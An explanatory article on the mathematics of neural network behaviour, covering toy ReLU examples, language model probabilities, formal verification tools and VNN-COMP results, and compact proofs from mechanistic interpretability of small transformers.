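# Can mathematics capture the behaviour of neural networks?

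## What a trained network is, mathematically

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. A computer takes in numbers, multiplies, adds and compares them in a fixed order, and outputs other numbers. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Image classifiers, the Go program AlphaGo and the language models behind chatbots were all built this way.

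Tests can't establish what a trained network will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Mathematics looks better placed to do so, because the weights are fixed once training stops and the operations that use them are ordinary arithmetic. A claim such as "the output never exceeds 5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1" is then a claim about a particular formula. It is true or false, like a claim about a polynomial, and if it is true, someone may be able to prove it. *On the Limits of Hierarchically Embedded Logic in Classical Neural Networks* (2025), which rebuilds networks out of logical predicates, states the premise that architecture and parameters together determine a network's output for any given input. Claims like the one above are therefore decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine in a finite time whether they are true.

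Hardly anyone disputes this. The disagreement starts with networks with billions of weights, where a true statement about the network may have no proof short enough for anyone to find.

### A network small enough to do by hand

The basic unit is the neuron, which Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write as σ(w·x + b). The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b (the bias), and applies a fixed function σ (the activation function) to the total. A layer is a group of neurons that share the same inputs. If their weights are the rows of a matrix W, the layer multiplies the input vector by W, adds a vector of biases, and applies σ to every entry. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, repeats this operation several times.

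The number of layers, their widths and the choice of σ make up the architecture, which describes a family of functions. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that specifying the weights picks out one network from this family. A proof about behaviour has to be about that particular network.

The most convenient activation function for proofs is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) defines a ReLU network without biases as an alternation of matrices and ReLUs, with no ReLU after the last matrix. Here is a very small one, with two inputs x1 and x2, two hidden units h1 and h2, and one output y:

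h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = h1 + h2

The first matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the second is the single row (1, 1), so the network has six weights. When x1 ≥ x2, h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = 0. When x2 is larger, h1 = 0 and h2 = x2 − x1. In both cases y = |x1 − x2|, which proves that the network computes the distance between its inputs for all of the infinitely many possible pairs.

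Most networks of practical interest choose among options, so suppose this one chooses between two words, A and B. A's raw score, or logit, is y, and B's is always 1. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so A gets probability e^y / (e^y + e). At the input (2, 0), the hidden units are 2 and 0, and y is 2. A's probability is then 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718), or about 0.731, and B's is about 0.269. In general, A is more likely than B exactly when the inputs differ by more than 1, and no input pushes A's probability below 1/(1 + e), or about 0.269.

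Other weights can give the same function. If you double the two weights that lead into h1 and halve the weight that leads out of it, every output stays the same. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, uses this rescaling to explain why many standard theorems of statistics fail for neural networks. Those theorems assume that changing the parameters always changes the model. So a mathematician can't simply apply the textbook results about fitted models to a network, even though every number in it is known.

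### From two words to a language model

A language model does the same kind of thing with a much longer list of words. In *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures*, Becker-Kahn (2024) complains that papers announcing such models seldom write out the function the model computes, and then writes it out for a GPT-3-style model.

Text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To build the vocabulary, a program starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often, until the list reaches a chosen size. An embedding matrix, whose entries come from training, assigns each token a vector of d numbers. A text of n tokens thus becomes a matrix X with n rows and d columns. (Real models also add information about each token's position, which Becker-Kahn mostly leaves aside.)

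Two kinds of layer then update X in turn. An MLP layer applies the same small MLP to every row separately and adds the result to X. An attention layer moves information between rows. It multiplies X by a trained matrix and then by X's transpose, which yields a score for every pair of positions. A softmax turns the scores for each position into weights that sum to one, and a mask sets the weights of all later positions to zero. Another trained matrix transforms the rows, and each row then receives a weighted mixture of the transformed versions of itself and the earlier rows. At the end, an "unembedding" matrix turns the last row into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts these logits into probabilities for the next token.

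A transformer has the same ingredients as the toy network, except that its attention layers multiply the input by itself, so the function no longer breaks into flat pieces as |x1 − x2| does. It can still be described briefly. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives essentially complete pseudocode in about 50 lines, compared with thousands of lines of working source code. Nearly all the complexity of a trained language model is in the values of its weights.

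The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the chain rule of probability extends this to whole answers, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) set out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. A program runs the model on the prompt, draws a token from the resulting distribution, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a particular answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer they form has probability 0.09. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, comes up about once in 38,000 attempts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that sequence probabilities can be astronomically small even though the probabilities of single tokens are usually above zero.

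The probabilities that a language model gives to all finite texts can add up to less than one, although most technical papers take for granted that the sum is one, according to the lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023). *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, by Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), gives an example with two symbols, a and b, in which a text never ends once it contains a b. At each step before the first b, the text ends with probability 0.1 and continues with another a with probability 0.7. The finite texts therefore have total probability 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or one third, and the text goes on forever with probability two thirds.

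Du and colleagues prove that transformers, the attention-based networks just described, don't have this defect. A model with a limited context has finitely many possible contexts, and softmax in exact arithmetic never outputs zero, so the end-of-text token's probability is always at least some ε > 0. The chance that an answer is still running after n tokens is therefore at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. So a language model defines a true probability distribution over finite answers for each prompt.

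### What the probabilities are probabilities of

A number such as 0.731 is exact whatever training produced it. Its meaning depends on the training.

Ordinary pretraining adjusts the weights to make the observed next tokens as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log p over the data. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the two terms of the expected loss for fine-tuning on example answers, which uses the same loss. One is the entropy of the data, which doesn't depend on the weights. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data's distribution to the model's, which measures mismatch and is zero only when the two agree. A perfect model would therefore reproduce the frequencies in its training text, so 0.731 for A would mean that 73.1 per cent of such passages continue with A. These are frequencies of text, and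 people do not write about events in proportion to how often they happen. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, give the example of a coin toss, where a model's probability for "heads" mixes the coin's bias with people's habits when they write about coins.

Reinforcement learning changes the target. The developer now scores whole answers with a reward r, and training raises the expected reward while it charges a penalty, of strength β, for KL divergence from the model as it stood before. Fan derives the best possible result, a standard formula:

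p(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here q is the earlier model, y is an answer, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the toy network at (2, 0), suppose B earns reward 1 and A earns nothing. With β = 1, the formula adds 1 to B's logit, so both logits are 2 and each word has probability one half. With β = 0.1, it adds 10, and A's probability falls to about 0.0001. Both probabilities depend on the old frequencies, the reward, and how much weight the developer gave the reward, so neither is a frequency in any text.

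Real training does not match the formula exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that algorithms approach the optimum by sampling answers, not by listing them all. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) argues that this gap matters when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As β shrinks, the ideal distribution approaches the old model with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. In one of Dymetman's examples, the old model gives five possible answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. In the ideal limit, the correct answers have probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and the wrong ones have zero.

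If a network cannot represent that ideal, the outcome depends on how the objective ranks the alternatives. Dymetman compares a distribution that is 93 per cent correct and close to the ideal mix with one that is 98 per cent correct but assigns probability 0.88 to a single answer. For small β, the objective favours the second. Dymetman's case rests on this kind of reasoning and a toy experiment, but it fits what others measure. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that models tuned to follow instructions collapse to one output where they should vary, that raising the randomness setting does not fix this, and that the tuning makes it worse than in the base models. The same models can accurately describe the right distribution when asked.

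Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin that lands heads more often than tails. The best guess is heads every time, so a model that aims at correct guesses should give heads probability 1, whatever the coin's true bias. A theorem that bounds a tuned model's probability of some answer bounds how often the model will produce that answer, but gives no information about how likely the answer is to be true.

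### Sources of chance and kinds of claim

Sampling is only one source of randomness. Even with the weights and the input (2, 0) fixed, sampling makes the toy network print A 73.1 per cent of the time and B the rest of the time.

The inputs can also be random. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. "Average behaviour" is defined only relative to an input distribution like this one. Here the average of y is 1/3, and the average probability of A is about 0.341. Nazeri and colleagues write that earlier estimates of how often language models produce harmful text treated the prompt as random, whereas their own method fixes the prompt and studies the randomness in the answer. Two published figures for "the probability of harm" may therefore measure different things.

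Finally, training usually starts from random weights, and laws about those weights describe what is typical across all the networks that could have been drawn. Such a law can be exact and still give little information about a particular network. If the two output weights of the toy architecture are drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, independently of the rest, the average of y over all draws is 0 at every input, but the network above has y = 2 at (2, 0).

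Claims about behaviour also differ in strength. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in a stated set and needs no input distribution. For example, if the inputs are between 0 and 1, they differ by at most 1, so y is at most 1 and A's probability is at most one half. For larger networks, the usual tool is bound propagation, which carries a whole set of possible values through the layers at once.

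The figure of 0.341 describes an average. It is more informative than "at most one half" about what usually happens, but it guarantees nothing about any single input. A bad outcome on one input in a million would hardly change it.

A claim can also hold with a stated probability. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by less than one half with probability 3/4, so with that probability A's share is below 0.378. The reader of such a claim has to know what is random, which here is the input. When engineers test a network on a random sample and report a bound with 99 per cent confidence, the randomness is in the draw of the sample, and the remaining 1 per cent is the risk of drawing a sample that gives a false bound.

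A guarantee for every input implies a bound on the average, though often a loose one, as 0.5 is for 0.341, but a bound on the average does not imply a guarantee for every input. Each of these claims applies only to its stated set of inputs. At (10, 0), well outside the square, A's probability is 0.9999.

### Answering every question by listing the cases

Computers approximate real numbers using a fixed number of bits, commonly 16 or 32, so each input can take only finitely many values. With 16 bits per input, the toy network has 2^32 possible combinations of inputs, about 4.3 billion, and an ordinary computer can run the network on all of them. Doing so can settle any claim about the network's outputs on those inputs, and it includes the effects of rounding, which a proof about the idealised formula leaves out.

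The same holds in principle for a language model. Its vocabulary is finite and so is its context, the text it can process at once, so there are finitely many prompts. Nazeri and colleagues represent the possible answers to one prompt as a tree. Each node branches into one child per token, and each path to a leaf is an answer whose probability is the product of the token probabilities along the path. The exact probability of a harmful answer can be found by expanding the whole tree, judging each leaf, and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones. Even if answers can be of unlimited length, a model that processes only the last C tokens moves among finitely many contexts, so the probability that a given word ever appears can be found by solving a finite system of linear equations. Every question about the outputs therefore has a computable answer, as long as someone can say for each output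 whether it counts.

The procedure is useless in practice because there are too many answers to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible answers of 100 tokens. A machine that had checked a billion billion answers every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them. Checking every possible prompt of 1,000 tokens would multiply the total by 10^5000.

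But as Nazeri and colleagues note, the size of the tree does not depend on the model's parameters. A model with a few hundred weights and the same vocabulary would have a tree just as large, even if all its weights were zero. Such a model's properties would be easy to prove, because it gives every token the same probability at every step. The toy network has infinitely many inputs if x1 and x2 are real numbers, and an argument with two cases covers them all. Hardness theorems limit how often such shortcuts can exist for networks in general, but the figure of 10^500 does not by itself rule one out for any particular network.

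## The case for proving properties over every input

Researchers in neural network verification write programs that look for such shortcuts automatically. Their case for proof is that testing can find a failure but can't rule one out, even after a million correct results. An image classifier for colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels takes 3,072 numbers as input. If each number can rise or fall by one step, testing only the combinations in which every number changes would take 2^3072 images, or about 10^925.

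Testers can search more cleverly with projected gradient descent, which starts from one input in the region and repeatedly nudges it in the direction that brings the output closer to failure. This still misses some failures. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose designers planted counterexamples (inputs that violate the stated property) where gradient search tends to overlook them. SuperSimple, an entry that searches only by projected gradient descent, found none in the benchmark's 60 problems, while the verifier α,β-CROWN found 45. The benchmark is artificial, so it doesn't show how often gradient search misses failures in ordinary networks.

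A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Checking every case is both sound and complete, but it takes too long. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound but proves nothing. Verification researchers try to build sound verifiers that finish within minutes and are as close to complete as possible.

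### Bounds on the toy network

The toy network computes h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and its logits are y = h1 + h2 for A and 1 for B. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, A's probability never exceeds 0.5. The proof relied on a person noticing that y = |x1 − x2|, but a verifier needs a procedure that works for any weights.

Bound propagation is such a procedure. Its simplest version keeps one interval for every quantity in the network:

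- x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, and so does x2 − x1.
- After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1.
- y is their sum, so it lies between 0 and 2.

At y = 2, A's probability is 0.731. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the claim, since the true range of y is 0 to 1. For y to reach 2, both hidden units would have to equal 1 at the same input, but they are never positive together. The intervals don't capture this because they give the range of each unit separately.

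One way to recover it is to split the problem by the sign of x1 − x2. In each case, the intervals show that one hidden unit is 0 and the other is at most 1, so y never exceeds 1, which proves the claim.

Linear relaxation keeps more of the connection from the start, because it bounds each unit's output between two straight lines. Suppose a unit's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive. On that range, ReLU(z) lies on or below the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins its two endpoints, and on or above the line αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the output is exactly 0 or z and needs no approximation.

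In the toy network, let z = x1 − x2, which runs from −1 to 1. Then h1 ≤ (1 + z)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − z)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, z cancels and y ≤ 1, which proves the claim without any split.

The lower bound depends on the slopes. With h1 ≥ z and h2 ≥ 0, the sum gives only y ≥ z, which can be as low as −1. With the same slope for both units, z cancels again and y ≥ 0, which is exact. In larger networks, nobody knows the best slopes in advance. α-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, improves them by gradient ascent, much as training improves weights.

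For a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the output. At each layer it replaces every unit with one of its two lines, until only a linear expression in the inputs is left. The maximum of this expression over a box is easy to find by setting each input to the top of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the bottom if it is negative.

### Branch-and-bound

Straight-line bounds can't prove every true property, even of the toy network. For example, y never exceeds x1 + x2 on the same square, so y − x1 − x2 is never above 0. But the best upper line for y is the constant 1, which shows only that y − x1 − x2 is at most 1 − x1 − x2, and that equals 1 when both inputs are 0. Splitting the square into two cases proves the claim. If x1 ≥ x2, then y is exactly x1 − x2, so y − x1 − x2 = −2·x2, which is never positive. The case x2 ≥ x1 works the same way.

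Branch-and-bound automates this alternation. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole region. If the bound is too loose, it picks a unit whose input can have either sign and creates two subproblems, one for each sign. It can also split the problem by halving the range of an input. It discards every subproblem in which the new bound proves the claim and splits the others again. If it finds an input that violates the claim, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample.

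α,β-CROWN joins these parts and runs them on graphics processors. Its β component feeds the extra condition from each split, such as x1 − x2 ≥ 0, back into the linear bounds. The program can also add "cutting planes", inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of units, and it hands some smaller networks to an exact integer-programming solver.

A complete search may need a case for every combination of undecided signs. With 300 undecided units, that is 2^300 cases, or about 10^90, and the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks in general. In practice, the search finishes most branches before deciding every sign. The best-known test is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that choose turn advisories to keep aircraft from colliding. Researchers check ten properties on these networks, which gives 186 problems in all. Early verifiers took from seconds to days per problem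 and left some unfinished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds, many of them in about two seconds. It proved 139 and refuted 47. SuperSimple, which uses the same kind of linear bounds with tuned slopes but no splitting, proved only 54.

### The 2026 competition

The yearly VNN-COMP contest, which began in 2020, is the field's main public measure of progress. Each instance consists of a network, a property with its input region, and a time limit. The people who propose a benchmark choose its time limits, for example 20 seconds per instance for a set of sentence classifiers and an average of 20 minutes for the large image classifier VGG-16. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. All tools run on rented machines of equal cost.

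Thirteen tools entered in 2026. The regular track had 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks, which the participants chose by vote. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 instances (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

α,β-CROWN had also won the year before. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it settled 2,575 instances, which is 95 per cent of the 2,699 in that year's regular track. The share fell slightly because the contest got harder. Seven of the eight benchmarks new to the regular track had been in a less popular extended track in 2025. The eighth consists of image classifiers whose designer deliberately included problems that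 α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and α,β-CROWN settled 63 per cent of it.

The table gives the winner's results on seven benchmarks, from Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues. "Settled" means the tool found a proof or a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Input region | Settled 2025 | Settled 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 13,000 | 5 | part of the space of aircraft states | 100% | 100% |
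| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | the whole square from −2 to 2 | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | a box around rewordings of one sentence | 100% | 100% |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | camera movements of around 0.01 mm | 99% | 99% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to one image, from one pixel to all | 100% | 100% |
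| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | changes to one image | 64.5% | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 62.5% | 61.5% |

The clearest gain is on CIFAR-100, where proofs rose from 100 to 127 out of 200. The comparison is rough because some benchmarks use new instances each year.

These percentages don't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary network. The designers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets removed problems that a basic version of CROWN could already solve, which lowers the scores. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and participants tend to vote for problems their tools can read. Still, the table shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner solved every instance for a network with 138 million parameters but did not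 solve more than a third of those for transformers with fewer than 80,000.

### Why the size of the region matters so much

Suppose x1 lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.2. Then x1 − x2 lies between 0.6 and 0.8, h2 is zero throughout, and plain intervals give y between 0.6 and 0.8, which is the exact range. The region is too small for either hidden unit to switch on or off, so the network is a single linear formula there. The same can happen in a ReLU network with 138 million parameters. If almost every unit keeps its sign across a tiny region, the verifier has little to approximate and needs about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

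A wider input region leaves more units undecided, meaning their input could be either positive or negative, and each one adds error. For a unit whose input runs from −r to r, the upper line passes r/2 above the true value at zero, so the error grows with the region. Error in one layer also widens the ranges in the next, which leaves more units undecided there and adds further error. Branch-and-bound can remove this error by splitting undecided units into separate cases, but each split may double the work. Ten undecided units give up to 1,024 cases, and a hundred give up to about 10^30.

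The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates this effect by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units. The rewrite doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to prove. The difficulty therefore depends on how the weights express the function as well as on the function itself.

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can also divide the input space into small pieces and treat each one separately. The lattice networks in the table have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so the verifier only has to divide a square. For a photograph with 3,072 values, cutting every range in half once would already give 2^3072 pieces.

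Large regions also contain real failures, and no verifier can prove a false claim. In a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with five sizes of region, no tool proved any of the 45 claims, and α,β-CROWN refuted 36. Even for networks trained to make such proofs easier, the share of claims proved falls quickly as regions grow. Ladner and colleagues include figures for two networks of the same design, each trained for one size of region. α,β-CROWN proved correct classification for 66 per cent of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, when pixel values could change by up to 2/255, and for 35 per cent when they could change by up to 8/255.

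A typical proof about a large network shows that it will give one particular photograph the same label after any change up to a certain small size. Such a proof covers more images than anyone could test, but each new photograph needs a new proof.

### Attention and softmax

A transformer's outputs are harder to bound over a set of inputs than a ReLU network's, for two reasons. An attention score is a product of two quantities that both vary with the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies a varying quantity by a fixed weight. Softmax also makes each position's weight depend on every position's score, so raising one score lowers all the other weights. By contrast, a ReLU unit depends on one number and has only two linear pieces.

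*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. Suppose an attention layer mixes three positions that contribute 0, 1 and 4 to the output, and the verifier has only the bounds 0 and 0.693 on each score, so each exponential lies between 1 and 2. If the verifier bounds each weight separately, the second and third weights can each fall to 1/5, which gives a lower bound of 1/5 + 4/5 = 1 on the output. But both weights can't be that low at once, because the second reaches 1/5 only when the third position has its highest score. The true minimum is 1.2, which occurs when the exponentials are 2, 2 and 1.

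Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that the minimum always occurs where every score is at one end of its interval. When one exponential t varies and the others are fixed, the mixture has the form (ct + a)/(t + d). Its slope has the same sign for every t, so its minimum is at an end of t's range. That leaves 2^K combinations for K positions, which a second theorem reduces to K + 1. The method sorts the positions by contribution, gives the m smallest contributions their highest scores and the rest their lowest, and tries every m from 0 to K. The example has four candidates, with values of 1.67, 1.25, 1.2 and 1.67. For 128 positions there are 129 candidates, compared with about 10^38 in a full search.

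The tests used small image classifiers with a single attention layer. One model distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. When every pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the older CROWN method certified 20.3 per cent of the correctly classified images, and the new method certified 77.8 per cent. For a model that classifies all ten digits, the figures were 3.3 and 12.9 per cent, even with changes limited to 0.02. In a model for pictures of clothing, which also has an MLP layer, certification at 0.02 rose from 5.6 to 14 per cent of all images, though the model classifies 70.8 per cent correctly. On one attention block with a skip connection, α-CROWN's tuned slopes certified more images than the new method's exact softmax bound, 41 per cent compared with 33.7 per cent.

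The same experiments show how quickly the bounds loosen as the region grows. For images of zeros and ones, a proof requires a positive lower bound on the margin by which the right answer leads. CROWN's average bound fell from 1.9 for changes of 0.02 to −8.3 for 0.03 and −74.5 for 0.05. A negative bound does not show that the network can be made to err. At 0.05, CROWN certified 0.2 per cent of the images, while the new method certified 26 per cent of the same images, so CROWN had failed to certify many images that were safe.

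Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can do better if it uses only the contributions and a separate interval for each score. Any further gain has to come from information that the intervals leave out, above all the fact that the scores move together because they come from the same input. Their models have one attention block, whereas large language models have dozens, and the looseness of the bounds in each block carries over to the next.

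The competition's vision transformers are just as modest, with two or three layers and about 60 per cent accuracy. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's figure needs caution because the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

The gap is wider still for language models. The regular track's one language benchmark, safeNLP, leaves the language model out of the proof. A pretrained model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only a classifier of about 4,000 parameters that reads 30 numbers per sentence. The classifier might detect that a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. The input region is the smallest box that contains various rewordings of one sentence. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved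 418 of the 1,080 claims and refuted 662, but a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof also doesn't cover rewordings outside the box, a limitation that comes from the choice of property. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that guarantees for full-size language models concern other things, such as a filter around the model, a distribution of prompts, or a record of the model's actions, and none of them covers the worst case of the network's own computation.

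### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. As *No Soundness in the Real World* explains, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The result can also depend on the order of operations. In double precision with rounding down, adding 1 to 2^53 and then subtracting 2^53 gives 0, but subtracting 2^53 from itself first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

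A proof that is correct in exact arithmetic can fail on a computer that rounds. Suppose the toy network computed B's logit by adding ten stored copies of 0.1 in double precision. The stored number is slightly larger than 0.1, so the exact total is slightly more than 1. A's logit is at most 1 on the square, so in exact arithmetic A never beats B. But the computer rounds after each addition and gets 0.9999999999999999. At the input (1, 0), A's logit is 1, so A wins.

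The competition's organisers ran into this problem in 2025, when some tools' counterexamples violated the property on one machine but satisfied it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the contest twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth when checking for violations. Under exact scoring, the tool NNV came first on CIFAR-100, with proofs for 190 of 200 instances. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong, and NNV came last. Another tool, SobolBox, samples inputs and infers that a property holds when it finds no violation, an inference its author describes as unsound. On the sentence classifiers, the tolerance turned 382 of the 795 "holds" answers that had earned SobolBox points into errors.

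A checker that relaxes the constraints by a small tolerance is checking a different claim. One tool can then correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the relaxed one.

Under the 2026 rule change, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the stated input region, and the organisers run it in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample counts and can overturn another tool's claim of a proof. If it does so only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the result can't count against other tools. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The organisers' run also involves rounding, so the status of a borderline case still depends on one particular implementation.

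A verifier can close part of the gap by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe a version of their method that does this, although their main results use ordinary arithmetic. They also checked one set of clothing images and found no certified margin between 0 and 0.0001, so rounding probably changed none of those verdicts. PyRAT's developers, whose tool came third in 2026, say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Covering every machine that might run the network is harder, because the proof has to allow for every order in which a machine might add the numbers.

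Verifiers can also have bugs. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable check for a proof, and they accept an answer of "holds" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. One benchmark tests for these errors with 100 small networks built from logical formulas whose answers are known, and SuperSimple got 14 of them wrong. The organisers' long-term goal is to require every tool to output proofs that a separate program can check.

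## The case that understanding a network shortens the proof

α,β-CROWN applies the same rules to every network and uses no account of what a particular network does, whereas the proof by hand for the toy network relied on knowing that it computes |x1 − x2|. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such accounts of trained networks by working out from the weights which algorithm a network carries out.

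In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed using these accounts to shorten proofs. If researchers understand a network, they should be able to prove how accurate it is with far less computation than running every input. The proof also tests their understanding, because a better account should give a shorter proof or a bound closer to the true accuracy. A compact proof gives a minimum for the share of all possible inputs that the network gets right, whereas a verifier's typical proof is about one photograph.

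Such a proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a particular program, given the weights of any network of a given design, never returns a number higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is a run of that program on one trained network. The theorem is short, so the length of the whole proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Gross and colleagues look for programs between two extremes. One extreme does no computation and always returns 0, and the other runs the network on every input and returns its exact accuracy. They assume exact arithmetic and leave rounding to later work.

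### Picking the largest number

As a test, Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, on Max-of-K, the task of naming the largest of K numbers. In the main experiments K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, which gives 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each model has one attention layer, no MLP and about 8,300 weights, and gives its answer at the last position. On average the models get 99.92 per cent of all inputs right.

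Without an MLP, the only nonlinear step is the softmax in the attention layer. The rest is matrix multiplication, so a program can multiply the matrices together in advance and store the products as tables:

- The attention table has 64 rows and 64 columns. For each possible last number, it gives the score that every other number receives.
- The copying table is the same size and gives the amount that attention to each number adds to each logit.
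- The direct table gives what the last number adds to the logits by a route around the attention layer.
- Two smaller tables hold the effects of position.

These tables show that the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. Attention scores rise by about 1.24 for each increase of one in the number, almost regardless of the last number. After the softmax, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. If 50 and 49 each appear once and the other two numbers are much smaller, 50 gets about 77 per cent of the weight. In the copying table, every number above about 6 adds more to its own logit than to any other. The direct and position tables have little effect.

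### What each shortcut saves and costs

Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs takes about 10^14 operations. The first shortcut relies on attention producing a weighted average. If the model answers 50 for both (50, 31, 31, 20) and (50, 8, 8, 20), it also answers 50 for (50, 31, 8, 20), because a mixture of 31 and 8 can't do worse than the worse of the two. Gross and colleagues prove a version of this that covers every input, so the program only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other.

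Suppose the largest number is 50 and appears once, and the last number is 20. There are 7,500 such inputs, but the program needs only 50 checks, one for each smaller number. If 45 of them pass, it counts 3 × 45², or 6,075, inputs as correct, since the 50 can be in any of three positions. If a number fails, the program excludes every input that contains it, including inputs the model gets right. The program also assumes the worst possible order of the numbers. Even so, it proves an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent, using about four million times fewer operations. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

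A program that runs in less than cubic time can't try every combination of three numbers. The sub-cubic proofs treat all numbers well below the largest as one group. They combine the most attention any member of the group could draw with the most harm any member could do to the logits, even if no single number does both. They also count an input as wrong if its second-largest number is too close to the largest, which applies to about 6.9 per cent of inputs in one closely studied model. The average bound falls to 70.2 per cent.

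That figure depends on a trick for bounding the sum of two quantities that vary together. Suppose the first is 10y plus or minus 1, the second is −10y plus or minus 1, and y is 0 or 1. Their sum is never below −2. Minimising each quantity separately gives −1 and −11, for a bound of −12. Moving the average part, 10y, from the first quantity to the second before minimising gives −2. Without this trick, the sub-cubic bound drops to 34.9 per cent.

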